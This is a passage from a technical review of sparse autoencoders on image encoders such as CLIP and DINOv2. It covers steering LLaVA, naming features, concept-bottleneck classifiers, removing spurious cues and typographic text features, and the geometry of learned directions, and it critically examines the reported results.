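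A follow-up the same year, *Case study: Interpreting, manipulating and controlling CLIP*, used an SAE with 81,920 features, of which about 60 were active on an average image. Steering was difficult because several features often seemed to represent the same thing. If three active features all stand for "dog", setting one to zero leaves the other two active.

### How many features steer CLIP?

Joseph and colleagues wanted a number for how precisely a feature controls CLIP's output. They use CLIP as a zero-shot classifier over 5,000 words, so that each image gets a probability for every word. They then set one feature to the same strength on all tokens and see how the probabilities change. If $P_x(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ for image $x$ before the edit and $\tilde{P}_x(w)$ the probability after it, the feature's steerability is

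$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde{P}_x(w) - P_x(w)\big)^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of images. Suppose every word starts with a probability near zero. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1. If it divides the probability equally between two words, it scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and with ten words it scores 0.1.

In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.1 at a strength of 150. Raising the strength further had no additional effect. About 100 of the features moved all the probability to one word, as a "dragon" feature did. Others had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds of words.

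Layer 11 is CLIP's last layer, followed only by a normalisation step and a linear map. A very strong edit there makes the embeddings of all images nearly identical, because the atom outweighs everything else in them. The score then mostly measures whether the atom, after the linear map, lies much closer to one word than to the others. It doesn't show how the feature affects later computation, because almost none follows layer 11.

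Joseph and colleagues also compared features with neurons in a sample of a quarter of each. Steering the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, and steering the neurons reached about 50. But the samples contained about 12,000 features and only 192 neurons, which works out to one word for every 22 features and one for every four neurons. The features reached more words because there were more of them. The share of units that can steer was similar for both. Testing 12,000 random directions would show how many words steering can reach without training a dictionary.

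A high steerability score doesn't mean that a feature stands for one concept. The formula uses the size of each change in probability, not the meaning of the words, so a feature that divides the probability between "carrot" and "organization" scores 0.5, the same as one that divides it between "dog" and "puppy". The score can also be too low for a coherent feature. One feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" without strongly favoring any one of them, probably because the vocabulary had no word for its exact concept.

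As a remedy, Joseph and colleagues propose measuring each promoted word's distance from the average word vector, then averaging those distances. They justify this for word vectors spread evenly over a sphere, but every word on such a sphere is about equally far from the average, so "carrot" and "organization" would still score the same as "dog" and "puppy". Averaging the promoted words' vectors first and measuring the length of the result would work better. Two perpendicular vectors of length one have an average of length 0.71, while two nearly identical ones have an average of length close to 1.

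### Steering LLaVA through its image encoder

Pach and colleagues tested whether edits in CLIP's image encoder change what LLaVA-1.5-7B writes. They used a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features at layer 22 of the encoder, replaced every token with its edited reconstruction, and didn't add the reconstruction error back. They left the language model unchanged.

In one example, LLaVA was given a white image and asked for a short love poem while a "pencil" feature was raised. As the feature's strength increased, the poem first mentioned attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. Negative strengths suppress a concept. As a "knife" feature was turned down, LLaVA first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils, then left them out while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

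For a larger test, they compared each of 100 features with a difference-of-means direction, a standard steering baseline computed as the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. To test insertion, they raised the feature and gave LLaVA ten varied prompts, such as "Invent a new holiday". To test suppression, they lowered the feature and asked LLaVA to describe images. The language model GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers.

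| | SAE feature | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| **Insertion:** concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Prompt still followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| **Suppression:** concept gone | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated concept kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE features were no better than the difference-of-means direction at inserting or removing the concept, but they did much less damage to the rest of the answer. This advantage is hard to interpret without results at several steering strengths, because with a weaker push along the difference-of-means direction, the model would probably follow the prompt more often and insert the concept less often. The concepts also came from the SAE's own features, so the test doesn't include any concepts the SAE lacks.

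In a simpler check on 1,000 features, Pach and colleagues showed LLaVA a white image, asked it to name the contents in one word, and used CLIP to measure the word's similarity to the 16 images that most activate the feature. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet images score 0.283 with their correct class name and 0.185 with a random one, so the steered average is about three quarters of the way from random to correct.

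An average like this can include many failures. Pach and colleagues note that some features that detect a concept have no clear effect when steered. Others have a broader effect than the images that activate them suggest. For example, steering a feature for golden retrievers can make LLaVA write about any kind of dog, perhaps because the language model doesn't distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does.

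### Choosing features by their effect

People usually choose a feature for steering by looking for one that activates on the right images or words. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this often selects the wrong features. When they strongly raised a feature that activates on the word "primary" in the language model Gemma 2, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, steering with a feature that makes the model more likely to output "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

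They measure the two roles separately. For each feature, they list the 20 words that its atom promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's activating words that appear on this list. For the output score, they raise the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the top-ranked listed word becomes. High input scores are common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, but few features have both.

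Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective. They tested this on AxBench, the benchmark of 500 concepts on which Wu and colleagues found SAEs weaker than simpler methods. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs scored 0.191 in the original study and 0.546 with the filter. But Arad and colleagues' set-up scored 0.293 without the filter, so the filter itself multiplied the score by 1.9. At layer 31, it raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. Prompting scored about 1.07.

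Later work on language models also found that steering depends on which features are selected. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activations best track a behaviour is suboptimal for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) improved steering by naming features with labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions, but steering still didn't match prompting on AxBench.

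In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored every image-encoder feature for both interpretability and steering. They followed Pach and colleagues' set-up at layer 22 of CLIP, with 65,536 features. They used an existing tool, CLIP-Dissect, to label each feature with the one of 1,197 concepts that best matched its activations across many images, and the quality of the match was the interpretability score. For the steering score, they showed LLaVA a white image, fixed the feature at a high value, asked for one word, and measured how similar in meaning that word was to the label. They then split the features at the average of each score.

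| | Steering above average | Steering below average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability above average | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Interpretability below average | 25.0% | 36.3% |

The table shows roughly how the interpretability and steering scores relate, but not how many features are good enough to use, because its cut-offs are averages. Of all features, 38.7% are above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steering. If the scores were unrelated, 17.0% would be above average in both, and the actual figure is only slightly higher. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 in place of CLIP and LLaVA's usual language model, the expected figure is 18.8% and the actual one is 19.8%. One-word answers are a noisy measure, so the true link may be stronger, but people can't pick good features for steering by interpretability alone.

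Kulkarni and colleagues therefore remove the features with the lowest combined scores and keep 30,000. They then train extra features for concepts the user names that are missing from the remaining dictionary. The original dictionary covers 96% of the 1,197 concepts but only 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words, so it often has no feature for what a user wants.

| Features | Average steering score, white image |
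|---|---|
| All original features | 0.203 |
| Removed | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.252 |
| Added for named concepts | 0.219 |
| Final dictionary | 0.250 |

The final dictionary's average is higher mainly because it leaves out poor features. The score also favors the kept features because Kulkarni and colleagues selected them partly by that score. New prompts and ordinary photographs would be a better test. The added features are more useful than the averages suggest, since they steer slightly better than a typical original feature and cover concepts that were missing.

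### Asking the model what a feature means

Steering can also help name features. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a multimodal model a white image, added one feature's atom to every token in the image encoder, and asked the model what it saw. They tested this on the open models InternVL3 and Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP encoder. For each encoder, they trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features.

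To check a description, they have an image generator draw it and see whether the picture activates the feature. The score is the probability that the picture activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph, so chance is 0.5. The results below are for the middle layer. Descriptions based on the images that most activate a feature also use heat maps showing where it fires.

| Source of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
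|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five images, with steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gives worse descriptions of a feature than the images that activate it most, but combining the two gives the best descriptions. Steering with random vectors of the same length did substantially worse than steering with real feature vectors, so the descriptions do depend on the feature. Descriptions also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, which suggests that a poor description can be due to the language model rather than the feature.

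Steering a feature on a white image avoids context that could confuse the description. One feature's top images showed birds on blossoming branches, and the description based on them named the bird, while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. In Gemma 3, 125 descriptions based on top images with heat maps named animals when they should have named backgrounds. Hiding everything outside the active region reduced this to 23, so a better way of displaying the top images removes most of this error without steering.

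Ferrando and colleagues also used steering to find SigLIP features for depth and for converging lines. Thasarathan and colleagues had found such features only in DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues call their examples anecdotal, but the examples suggest that a concept missing from one dictionary may still be present in the encoder.

### Changing one object in a picture

Raising or lowering a feature on every token affects the whole image. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether one can remove or replace a single object without changing the rest of the scene. They used 100 photographs from COCO and had a language model judge the descriptions. An edit is clean if it succeeds without adding details that aren't in the photograph.

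The VISTA paper compares its method with Pach and colleagues' SAE and PatchSAE, which both steer CLIP. VISTA instead edits inside the language model, using an SAE that others had trained on text, so the features already have names. It trains the linear map between the image encoder and the language model so that this SAE can reconstruct the image tokens. "Invented" means that the edit succeeded but the description included false details.

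| Method | Removal: clean / invented / failed | Replacement: clean / invented / failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues' SAE, all tokens | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |
| Pach and colleagues' SAE, object's tokens | 24 / 23 / 53 | 23 / 14 / 63 |
| PatchSAE, object's tokens | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
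| The same, without the SAE training | 10 / 2 / 88 | 3 / 0 / 97 |

Steering all of CLIP's tokens removed the object in 95 of 100 cases but nearly always led to invented details. Pach and colleagues found that 81.4% of unrelated content survives suppression, but they used a different test. They checked whether LLaVA still described unrelated images correctly, whereas Kravets and colleagues penalised any false detail about the edited image. Some of the invented details may also come from replacing every token with its reconstruction. Encoding and decoding the tokens without changing any feature would show how many.

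VISTA with DINOv2 did best, but it isn't clear that the language model is a better place to steer than the encoder, because VISTA with CLIP failed more often than both methods that edit CLIP directly. The choice of encoder seems to matter more, because DINOv2 keeps information about an object in the object's own patches. In Kravets and colleagues' tests with their smallest language model, the token on which a concept was strongest fell inside the right object's box 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP. If the information about a cat is spread over the whole picture, editing only the cat's patches leaves much of that information in place.

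Even the best method left a gap where the object had been. After Kravets and colleagues removed a cat from a couch, the language model described a person in a white shirt sitting there. Replacing the cat with a dog worked better, probably because it gave the model something definite to describe.

Other recent methods choose features according to the question as well as the image. *NeuronEye* (2026) groups related visual features, selects the groups relevant to the user's question and activates them only in certain patches. Earlier systems for reducing false descriptions suppressed the same features whatever the question. *Dr. No* (2026) aims to make a multimodal model decline questions that can't be answered from the image. It steers features associated with declining or committing to an answer, so it targets the model's behaviour rather than an object in the picture.

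## Can dictionaries make image classifiers interpretable and correctable?

Concept bottleneck models classify images from scores for named concepts. The original models need training images with a label for every concept. Later versions ask a language model which concepts might help with the task, but Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discover-then-Name* that the image encoder is not guaranteed to detect those concepts. They instead use an SAE to find the concepts the encoder represents, then name them.

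### Discover, name, classify

Their method has three steps:

1. Train a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty on CLIP's image embeddings of CC3M, the set of captioned web images.
2. Run the 20,000 most common English words through CLIP's text encoder, and name each feature after the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's atom.
3. Freeze the SAE and train a linear classifier on the feature strengths. An L1 penalty on the classifier's weights makes each class depend on few features.

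Only the classifier needs class labels, so one named dictionary can serve many classification tasks. An atom is roughly what the SAE would decode if only its feature were active, so its name is the word that CLIP would rank first as a caption for that concept alone.

The classifier's score for class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i z_i\, w_{ci},$$

where $w_{ci}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for that class. Each term in the sum is a contribution with a name. For a photograph of a junkyard, Rao and colleagues found that "corrosion" contributed most and "car" came second. In another junkyard photograph, "tractor" took second place. The table works through such a prediction with invented numbers and no bias terms.

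| Feature | Strength | Weight for "junkyard" | Contribution | Weight for "parking lot" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Car | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Abandoned | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 3.0 | | 1.6 |

The answer is "junkyard", which scores 3.0 against 1.6 for "parking lot". Setting "corrosion" to zero lowers the junkyard score to 1.2, so the answer becomes "parking lot".

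The contributions add up exactly to the score, which is not true of most explanations of neural networks. But they explain only the step from features to classes. CLIP and the SAE's encoder determine whether "corrosion" is active, and they are as hard to interpret as before. Some contributions also need interpreting. For example, "toaster" counted towards classifying one image as a junkyard, apparently because of the corroded metal, and "everest" counted towards classifying another as a glacier.

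### Accuracy

The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/16, with a linear probe on the raw embedding for comparison.

| | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.6% | 41.2% | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| Rao and colleagues | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |

The large gain over zero-shot CLIP comes from training on class labels. The linear probe is the fairer comparison because it uses the same labels. The bottleneck scores at most one percentage point below the probe, except with CLIP's ResNet-50, where the gap reaches 2.8 points on CIFAR-100. On ViT-B/16, the method beats several earlier bottlenecks whose concepts were chosen for each task.

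None of this is evidence that the names are right. Training and prediction don't use the names, so shuffling them among the features would leave every number in the table unchanged.

### How often are the names right?

Rao and colleagues asked people whether the images that most activate a feature share a concept, and whether the feature's assigned name fits that concept. People rated their features clearly higher than CLIP's own neurons. Ratings fell as the similarity between a feature's dictionary vector and its assigned word fell, and some low-similarity features had no consistent concept. Low similarity is therefore a sign that a name may be wrong.

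They also tested the names on SUN Attributes, a set of scenes with labelled attributes, using the Jaccard index (the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union). The SAE scored 18.3%, slightly below the 22.0% from matching images to the attribute names directly with CLIP, the encoder it was trained on. Both scores are low. For two sets of equal size, they mean that about 31% and 36% of the members are shared.

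Some naming errors come from the vocabulary. The procedure named two features "tree", although one fires on Christmas trees and the other on trees in fields. Adding "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the vocabulary gave each the right name. When the researchers removed the word for bridges, the features for arch and suspension bridges became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known examples. The procedure always picks the nearest word, so it names every feature even when no word fits. Zaigrajew and colleagues' stricter test avoids this, but it left most features unnamed.

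CLIP's similarity scores are also a poor guide to whether a concept is present. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares images of the same class with and without a given concept, and finds that CLIP gives the higher score to images without it in 40–50% of cases. This mostly affects bottlenecks that use text similarity as the concept score. Discover-then-Name uses similarity only to name each concept, and takes the concept's strength from the SAE's encoder.

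*CFM* tests concept names more directly. A language model judges whether each of the ten strongest concepts for a COCO photograph is in the picture. The test is then repeated with ten random names from the same dictionary, because names from a dictionary full of common objects would often be correct by chance.

### A dictionary of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid the naming step by fixing the dictionary in advance. Their atoms are CLIP's text embeddings of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, the most common ones in a large set of web captions after removing near-duplicates. For an image embedding $x$, SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ that minimise

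$$\lVert Cw - x \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i , \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

where the columns of $C$ are the text embeddings. This is the usual SAE objective with a fixed dictionary, solved separately for each image instead of by a trained encoder. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the space, so the method first subtracts the average of each. Most decompositions use 5 to 20 words. The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

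SpLiCE can't give an atom the wrong name, but it can still assign an image words that aren't literally true of it. For example, it describes curly-coated retrievers as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which is an excellent description even though the picture contains no poodle. If a concept needs more than two words, SpLiCE has to build it from other concepts or leave it out.

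With 20 to 35 words per image, zero-shot accuracy falls from 67% to 66% on SUN397 (scenes), from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007 (both everyday objects). Yet the reconstructions are often no closer in angle to the original embeddings than those from a random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues think the reconstructions lose information unrelated to the image's meaning. They also report 97% accuracy for linear probes on CIFAR-100 with a Base-size CLIP, but the table above gives only 83.1% for a version with smaller patches, so the zero-shot results are safer to rely on.

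*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes SpLiCE as mainly a tool for explanation, and its most convincing results are explanatory. In CIFAR-100's class "woman", "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts, with nothing comparable for "man". The images confirm this, since at least 70 of the 600 show women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. SpLiCE also associated monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of ImageNet's validation images of them show purple flowers. Users don't have to suspect such biases beforehand to find them, and can check them by looking at the images.

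### Using features to choose the words

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) combines the two approaches. It uses an SAE to find features in CLIP's embeddings and a multimodal language model to describe the images that activate each one. A language model then scores the candidate concepts, favouring those that are visible and useful for the task and rejecting shortcuts such as backgrounds. An algorithm picks the remaining concepts whose text embeddings best reconstruct the image embeddings. The final classifier represents each image as a sparse sum of those text embeddings and predicts the class from that sum, so the SAE's features are used only to suggest the vocabulary of concepts.

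Across 11 datasets with CLIP ViT-L/14, the method averages 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe and 85.72% for LaBo, an earlier bottleneck model whose concepts came from a language model. It trails the probe most on skin tumours (81.4% against 83.2%) and satellite images (93.3% against 95.0%).

Without training on class labels, the reconstructed embeddings score 69.73% on average and the originals 69.69%. Gong and colleagues count this as a strength, but the close match may not depend on which words they chose. Enough independent word vectors can rebuild an embedding almost perfectly whatever the words mean, especially if weights can be negative, which their standard sparse-coding procedure allows. Running the same classifier with randomly chosen words would show how much the selection contributes.

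A bottleneck with thousands of concepts is also hard to check. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer by building a bottleneck that imitates a black-box classifier trained on the same encoder. Each round finds the images on which the two differ most and locates the patches that influence the black box but not the bottleneck. It then adds the SAE feature active in those patches that explains most of the remaining difference. The final classifier is trained to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so that easy images need fewer.

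Across six image and two text datasets, this method gives fewer and more consistent concepts than other methods that don't use concept labels, and its accuracy is close to the black-box model's. A small set of concepts can also be named better. Stammer and colleagues argue that a single comparison with CLIP's text embeddings misses the boundaries of a concept. They recommend testing each name on edited images, for example to check whether a feature responds to colour or shape. This is too much work for a whole dictionary but practical for a few dozen features, and people can then review the names themselves.

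### Do sparse features generalise better than the embedding?

A sparse code might also make a classifier more robust if it separates the object from incidental details. The linear classifiers that Olson and colleagues trained on SAE features of ImageNet photographs are a test of this. The table compares them with classifiers trained on the raw embedding, on ImageNet and on four other image sets of the same classes. The last column is the average of the four before it.

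| Encoder | Input | ImageNet | New photos | Sketches | Hard photos | Artistic renditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Embedding | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% | 67.6% |
| DINOv2 | SAE | 83.8% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| CLIP | Embedding | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 55.8% |
| CLIP | SAE | 81.9% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
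| ResNet | Embedding | 80.1% | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| ResNet | SAE | 78.3% | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% | 29.4% |

The paper concludes that SAE features improve generalisation. The table supports this for new photographs with DINOv2 and CLIP, but the average over the four shifted sets falls for all three encoders. DINOv2 loses almost nine points on artistic renditions, more than it gains on the other sets combined.

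The gains that do exist may partly reflect weak baselines. Both kinds of classifier used the same training settings, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might improve the classifier trained on the raw embedding. But an SAE trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the raw embedding, so the gains don't come only from giving the classifier more inputs.

### Correcting a classifier by reading its concepts

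Waterbirds, a standard test of whether classifiers rely on misleading cues, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the version Rao and colleagues used, every landbird in the training set is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. In the test set, the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck with only five concepts per class, then removed either the concepts about birds or all the others.

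| Test images | Before the edit | Bird concepts kept | Bird concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |

Keeping only bird concepts raises worst-group accuracy from 57.5% to 71.3% and lowers accuracy on the matching groups by less than two points. The opposite edit is a good control because it makes the classifier mostly follow the background. The correction requires a person to read a handful of concept names, but no background labels.

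Even after the edit, waterbirds on land still score 20 points below waterbirds on water. The features named after birds may still respond to the background; a "duck" feature, for example, could also fire on water. This is also an easy case, with only two classes and one known cue. Comparing the small bottleneck with a linear probe trained on the same images would show whether it started at a disadvantage.

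Bhalla and colleagues made a similar edit on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered zero-shot accuracy from 88% to 69% for detecting glasses, but only from 97% to 96% for gender. With a linear probe, accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for gender. The removal, which they call surgical, looks incomplete. If half the test faces wore glasses, guessing would score 50%, so an accuracy of 69% would mean that the weights of other words still carry some information about glasses.

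### Setting features to zero inside CLIP

Joseph and colleagues correct CLIP itself rather than a classifier on top of it. They use CLIP ViT-B/32 as a zero-shot classifier of gender on CelebA, where blonde hair is the misleading cue, and of bird type on Waterbirds. At a given layer, they select every feature whose average activation is higher on images with the cue than on images without it, by at least a threshold $\tau$:

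$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{cue}}[z_i] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{no cue}}[z_i] + \tau .$$

Then they set those features to zero. They choose $\tau$ on validation images using two rules. Under the strict rule, they seek the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritize the worst group and allow accuracy on the other groups to drop by up to 4%. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy over all layers and SAEs.

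| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 77.78% | 22.43% |
| SAE features, strict | 81.11% | 24.61% |
| SAE features, relaxed | 86.67% | 36.60% |
| CLIP's neurons, strict | 78.89% | 22.43% |
| CLIP's neurons, relaxed | 80.56% | 22.43% |
| Random SAE features, relaxed | 78.89% | 22.59% |

The controls show that the choice of features to remove matters, and that features work better than neurons. But the strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, which would mean the edit raised correct answers from 140 to 146. This result is also the best of 58 combinations of layer and SAE. Most of those combinations produced at least a slight improvement, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

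On Waterbirds, most combinations changed nothing under the strict rule. The best layer looks better in the paper's main table than in the detailed results, because the main table pairs the worst-group accuracy of one SAE (24.61%) with the overall accuracy of another (71.95%). The first SAE left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 68.99%, and the second slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. Even under the relaxed rule, worst-group accuracy was 36.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

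### Misleading text

The same method works better against written words that mislead CLIP. Researchers can add these words to the images themselves, so nobody has to label the cue. Joseph and colleagues removed the 495 text-related features from the last layer and compared the result with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains a token to insert before each class name. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks of images with misleading text.

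| | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Alone, the SAE edit beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point after rounding. Combining the two matches or beats Defense-Prefix alone on all three benchmarks, with the clearest gain on the third, from 83% to 88%. They are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes the text encoder's input, while the SAE edit changes the image encoder.

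The edit lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. It would probably lower accuracy more on tasks where the writing in an image is informative, such as recognising a product from its packaging.

### Changing one prediction at a time

Stevens and colleagues use edits to test explanations of single predictions rather than to correct a whole classifier. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP ViT-B/16 that reached 79.9% accuracy on 200 bird species, and suppressed one feature at a time.

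| Suppressed feature | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| Black necklace on the chest | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |

In each case, the newly predicted species resembles the original but lacks the trait. This is better evidence than a changed prediction alone, because a random disturbance would seldom switch the prediction to a similar species without that trait.

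They did the same for segmentation, using a linear head that labels each patch from DINOv2's output. When they suppressed a "sand" feature on every patch of a beach scene, the head relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed. Suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars and a van from the segmentation of a street scene.

Stevens and colleagues take the stability of the other patches as a sign that the features are independent. But some of that stability comes from the method itself. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on a patch where it is already zero, so the edit can affect that patch only through attention in the one remaining layer. Removing one of several features active on the same patch would be a harder test of independence.

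They found these examples by exploring the dictionary, and they don't report how often such edits succeed. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes controls that would help, though for a convolutional network rather than a vision transformer. Sharma counts how often the predicted class changes after suppressing a chosen feature, suppressing a random one, or passing on the reconstruction unedited. Sharma concludes that information about a class is often spread over several features and image regions. If so, a concept may matter to a prediction even if removing one feature doesn't change it.

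### When labels are available

Joseph and colleagues need to know which CelebA and Waterbirds images contain the cue, and they also need the correct classes to tune $\tau$. Someone with all those labels could train a linear classifier on equal numbers of images from each group, or find a single direction for the cue and remove it from the embeddings. The paper's tables include neither method. This omission matters because one of the works the paper follows for its set-up is *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, by Idrissi and colleagues (2022). Removing features leaves CLIP usable for classes nobody has trained on, but so does removing a single direction.

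It is less clear that concept labels improve accuracy. On CLIP's ResNet-50, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) reports 73.8% accuracy for a linear probe, 68.0% to 74.2% for four bottlenecks without concept labels, and 65.0% to 74.1% for six trained with them. However, Klotz and colleagues found that linear probes trained on labels detect a particular attribute better than small sets of SAE features do.

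When a cue is known and labeled, balanced retraining is the baseline to beat, and no published result here shows an SAE beating it. Dictionaries are more useful when nobody has thought of the cue yet, as with the swimwear in CIFAR-100. The two methods can also be combined, with a dictionary suggesting the cue and people then labeling a few hundred images for it and retraining the classifier. The correction would then work even if the cue had been split across many SAE features or misnamed.

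## Are sparse directions the right units for image encoders?

When researchers steer an encoder or correct a classifier with an SAE, they treat each concept as a direction whose strength they can change independently. Recent work challenges this approach. Directions may describe the shape of DINOv2's activations poorly, single neurons may be readable without an SAE, and it may be better to train an encoder to be sparse than to decompose it afterwards.

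### How DINOv2's atoms are arranged

In their DINOv2 study, Fel and colleagues compare their 32,000 atoms with what the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Most pairs of atoms are close to perpendicular, as predicted, but some atoms form tight clusters, and atoms are more alike overall than random directions. They are also concentrated in a small part of the space. One reason could be that the activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an SAE trained on squared error puts more atoms along those directions.

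The type of SAE may explain part of the similarity. This dictionary is archetypal, so its atoms resemble real activations, which usually contain several concepts. Even if the hypothesis were exactly true and every patch were the sum of ten perpendicular directions at equal strength, two patches that shared three of those directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Atoms that resemble whole patches would overlap in the same way. Repeating the measurement on an ordinary TopK dictionary would show how much of the similarity comes from DINOv2 itself.

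Some atoms form nearly opposite pairs, such as vertical and horizontal lines, or white and black shirts. Strictly, the hypothesis rules out these pairs because it requires dot products near 0 and theirs are close to −1, but a small change would allow them. An SAE can't give an atom a negative strength, so it needs two atoms to represent an axis from black to white, one for each end. The tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained also stored features in opposite pairs.

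Fel and colleagues also tested whether atoms that often fire together point in similar directions. The correlation was only 0.28, and they note that training an SAE to reconstruct activations may produce a positive correlation anyway.

### Position, and the tokens of one image

Fel and colleagues trained linear decoders on DINOv2 to predict each token's position in the image. The decoders recovered the exact position up to layer 8, after which their accuracy fell sharply. The directions they used spanned many dimensions in early layers and only about two in the last ones. DINOv2 seems to start with a separate code for each position and end with something like a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

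They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which all the tokens of a single image vary most. A few directions explained most of the variance. When they coloured each patch by its values along the top three, the colours changed smoothly within objects and often shifted at their edges. A patch's position in the image corresponded to roughly the third to fifth directions, but it doesn't explain this pattern, because the maps stayed smooth without it.

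The patch tokens of a photograph form a connected, low-dimensional cloud, which Fel and colleagues see as a sign of structure beyond sparse directions. However, sparse directions can also produce such a cloud. If all the patches draw on the same set of 20 features, their tokens span at most 20 dimensions, apart from a fixed offset. The cloud will also look smooth if the strengths of those features change gradually from patch to patch.

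### Landmarks instead of directions

Fel and colleagues propose that a token locates itself among landmarks. A patch of rabbit fur might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. Each group of landmarks contributes a weighted average, and the token is the sum of these contributions:

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} \sum_j w_{gj}\, a_{gj}, \qquad w_{gj} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{gj} = 1 .$$

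Here $a_{gj}$ is landmark $j$ in group $g$, $w_{gj}$ is its weight, and $S$ is the small set of groups that the token uses. This is called the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, named after the Minkowski sum, which is the shape made by adding every point of one shape to every point of another.

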